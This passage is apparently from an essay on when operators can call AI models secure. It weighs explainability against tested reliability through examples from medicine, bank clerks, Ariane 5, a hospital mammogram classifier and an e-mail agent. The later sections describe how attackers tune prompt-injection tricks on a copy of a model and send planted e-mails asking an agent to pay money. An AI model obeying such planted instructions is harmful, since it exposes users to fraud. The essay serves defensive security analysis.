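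Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make it less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Expert judgement is not always a better guide than a formula, either. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods despite strong evidence for them. A model that has done well in careful trials may therefore be safer than a procedure that someone can explain but nobody has tested.

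This is a good objection to the strong version, which would have kept useful drugs from patients for decades. It does not affect the weak version, because no adversary studies the trial to find a way to make the drug fail. If future patients resemble those in the trial, k is small and the results apply to them too. Doctors also limit doses and watch for side effects, and regulators can withdraw a drug.

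Medicine faces a problem similar to that of computer security when the environment does adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that cured nearly everyone in its trials may fail years later, even though the drug hasn't changed. Knowing how penicillin kills bacteria did not prevent resistance to it.

### Staff who can be deceived

Employers cannot inspect their staff's reasoning, and fraudsters often deceive people. If a company can still trust a clerk, it may seem inconsistent to demand more of a model.

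One difference between models and people is that a company can run thousands of copies of the same model. If a trick fools 1% of people and a fraudster tries it on 10,000 clerks, about 100 will fall for it. Each additional victim takes more work, and clerks who notice the trick can warn others.

Suppose that 10,000 companies use the same agent, and that any given trick has a 1% chance of working on it. An attacker with access to a copy can test different tricks on it without any of the companies seeing the failed attempts. Finding one that works takes about 100 attempts on average, and the attacker can then use it on all 10,000 companies. The trick may not work every time, because models pick their words partly at random.

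Employers also don't rely on their staff being impossible to deceive. A bank limits how much a clerk can transfer, requires a second signature for large sums, keeps records and can take a dishonest clerk to court. Most of these checks are external limits on the harm a clerk can cause, so the bank already applies the weak version to people. A company that gives an agent a clerk's powers without similar checks trusts the agent more than it would trust the clerk.

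The objection defeats the strong version, at least if it is meant as a general rule. Nobody can explain people's behavior by the computations inside them, so the rule would forbid employing anyone.

### Software that people understand

Attackers regularly break conventional software, even though people wrote every line of it. It can also fail without an attacker. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its navigation software tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. The developers had reused code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

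Such failures show that being able to explain a system does not make it secure. Neither version implies that it does, but the strong version looks less attractive if so many systems that meet its requirement are still open to attack.

Understanding still makes failures easier to repair. Investigators traced the loss of Ariane 5 to a single conversion between number formats. Programmers understood SQL injection well enough to prevent it completely with parameterised queries. By contrast, retraining KataGo on the ring attack did not stop variations of it.

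Herley's work suggests a further problem with the strong version, which claims that a system can be secure only if someone can explain it. Refuting that claim would require an example of an unexplained system that is secure. But no observation can establish that a system is secure, so nobody can produce such an example. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley says that many people accept that observation can't establish security but overlook this consequence.

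Rules that nobody can refute tend to accumulate. One example in Herley's talk is the advice to use a different strong, random password for every account. A person with 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password would have to memorise 4,524 random bits, including those needed to remember which password belongs to which account. That is equivalent to learning 1,361 digits of pi.

The weak version avoids this problem because it is about what operators are entitled to claim. Under this version, an unexplained model may be perfectly secure, but the operator cannot know this from the record alone.

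The strong version would also rule out learned models for the tasks where people most need them. The talk *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy* points out that people would not need machine learning if they could say precisely what a model should do. According to the talk, the best they can hope for is to verify certain properties.

### Philosophers who ground trust in reliable processes

Some philosophers argue that people can trust a computation's results without seeing inside it. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from the fact that large computer simulations have too many steps for anyone to check. If trust required checking every step, scientists could not rely on these simulations.

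Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. For example, people may trust a good espresso machine without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations but add that researchers must have reasons for calling a simulation reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

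- Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- They compare different models, to see whether a result depends on the details of one of them.
- They consider how well similar methods have worked in the past.
- They ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

One example of comparing models involves two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. They predicted nearly the same timing for the peak, although the share of people infected differed by 5% to 10%. The agreement on timing is a reason to believe the prediction was not a quirk of either model.

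Durán later extended the theory from simulations to other algorithms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes work that applies the theory to medical AI. According to that work, transparency can contribute to trust but is not a sufficient reason for it.

If this theory is right, the strong version is wrong, because people can have good reason to trust a process that nobody can follow. But the theory does not justify calling such a process secure. Durán and Formanek say a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a *similar* situation, all else being equal. This is close to the first premise of the argument, and an attacker looks for situations that differ in the ways that matter.

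The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single egregious error can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that it depends on whether the error recurs when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions. An error that recurs is probably systematic, while one that disappears may have been bad luck. An adversarial example that fools an image classifier usually fools it every time, so by this test the error is probably systematic.

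Durán proposes that users should sometimes respond to systematic errors by temporarily suspending their trust. His example is a face-recognition program that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. Users should stop relying on it until people stop wearing masks or someone adapts the program. He also holds that users must replace a measure of reliability when a better one undermines it. Under this rule, an operator who learns that adaptive attacks succeed against a model can no longer cite its accuracy on ordinary inputs as evidence of security.

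Durán's rules lead to much the same conclusion about attackers as the weak version. But an operator can see that people are wearing masks, whereas a malicious e-mail may look like any other, so the operator cannot wait for a sign that conditions have changed and has to withhold trust in advance wherever a stranger can supply the input.

### A tumour classifier in a closed hospital system

According to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston ran all of its roughly 50,000 screening mammograms a year through a deep-learning model and gave the results to the radiologist. Suppose a hospital of that size uses a classifier nobody can explain, and every image comes from its own scanners over a closed network.

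If one mammogram in 200 shows cancer, a year's pictures include about 250 cancers. If the classifier finds 225 of these, its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The hospital has to follow up the other patients to find out which cancers the classifier missed. This detection rate is good evidence of how well the classifier will do next year, provided the patients and scanners stay much the same.

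The strong version would forbid the classifier even if it found more cancers than any alternative. The weak version allows the hospital to use it and to publish its detection rate as a claim about reliability. If the hospital also claims that outsiders cannot manipulate the diagnoses, it needs a further justification. The closed network can provide one, because although the classifier may well have adversarial examples, outsiders have no way to submit them.

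That justification is only as strong as the access controls. An employee might alter images, and would have a motive if, for example, an insurer began to pay for treatment based on the classifier's output. A dishonest supplier might have planted a backdoor, though someone would still have to put the trigger into an image unless it occurs there naturally. The radiologist provides another check only if they examine the images independently and sometimes overrule the classifier.

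Some changes happen without an attacker. If the hospital buys a new type of scanner, Durán's rule would require it to stop relying on the old detection rate until it has tested the classifier on pictures from that scanner. If it starts accepting pictures that people upload from home, it can no longer base any claim about manipulation on the network being closed.

### An e-mail agent that reads strangers' messages

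Anyone who knows a user's address can send input to an agent that reads the user's e-mail. If the agent has handled a million messages without an incident, the operator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it mishandles fewer than about 3 in a million messages of the same kind. But this bound does not apply to an attacker who tests hundreds of texts on a copy of the agent and sends the one that worked, because that message is not of the same kind.

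The weak version therefore rules out a claim of security based on this record. Nobody has a proof about the model or a sufficiently complete explanation of it, so security has to rest on limiting the harm the model can do. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's old principle of fail-safe defaults says that a system should refuse a request unless it has a reason to allow it. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) argues that learned systems cannot have such defaults without verification and admission control (deciding which inputs to let in). Nobody can yet reliably recognise which e-mails are safe for an agent to read, so the operator has to apply the default to the agent's actions instead.

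For example, the operator could let the agent read messages and draft replies, while ordinary software blocks all payments and asks the user before anything is sent or deleted. The operator could claim that a stranger's e-mail cannot make the agent pay anyone, even if the model follows every instruction in it. This claim does not depend on the model's past reliability. Designs such as CaMeL let the agent do more while keeping this kind of guarantee.

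The size of the possible harm matters because an attacker can write to many users at once. An attack that works 0.1% of the time will succeed about 100 times if the attacker sends it to 100,000 people. If the agents can make payments and each one sends $5,000, the amount in one of the planted texts that Forcepoint found, the victims lose about $500,000. If the agents can only write summaries, about 100 people get a misleading one.

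No limit on the agent's actions prevents a misleading summary, which can still do damage. The operator's only evidence that summaries are accurate is the agent's record on ordinary mail. The operator can publish that record as a measure of reliability, but should tell users to read important messages themselves.
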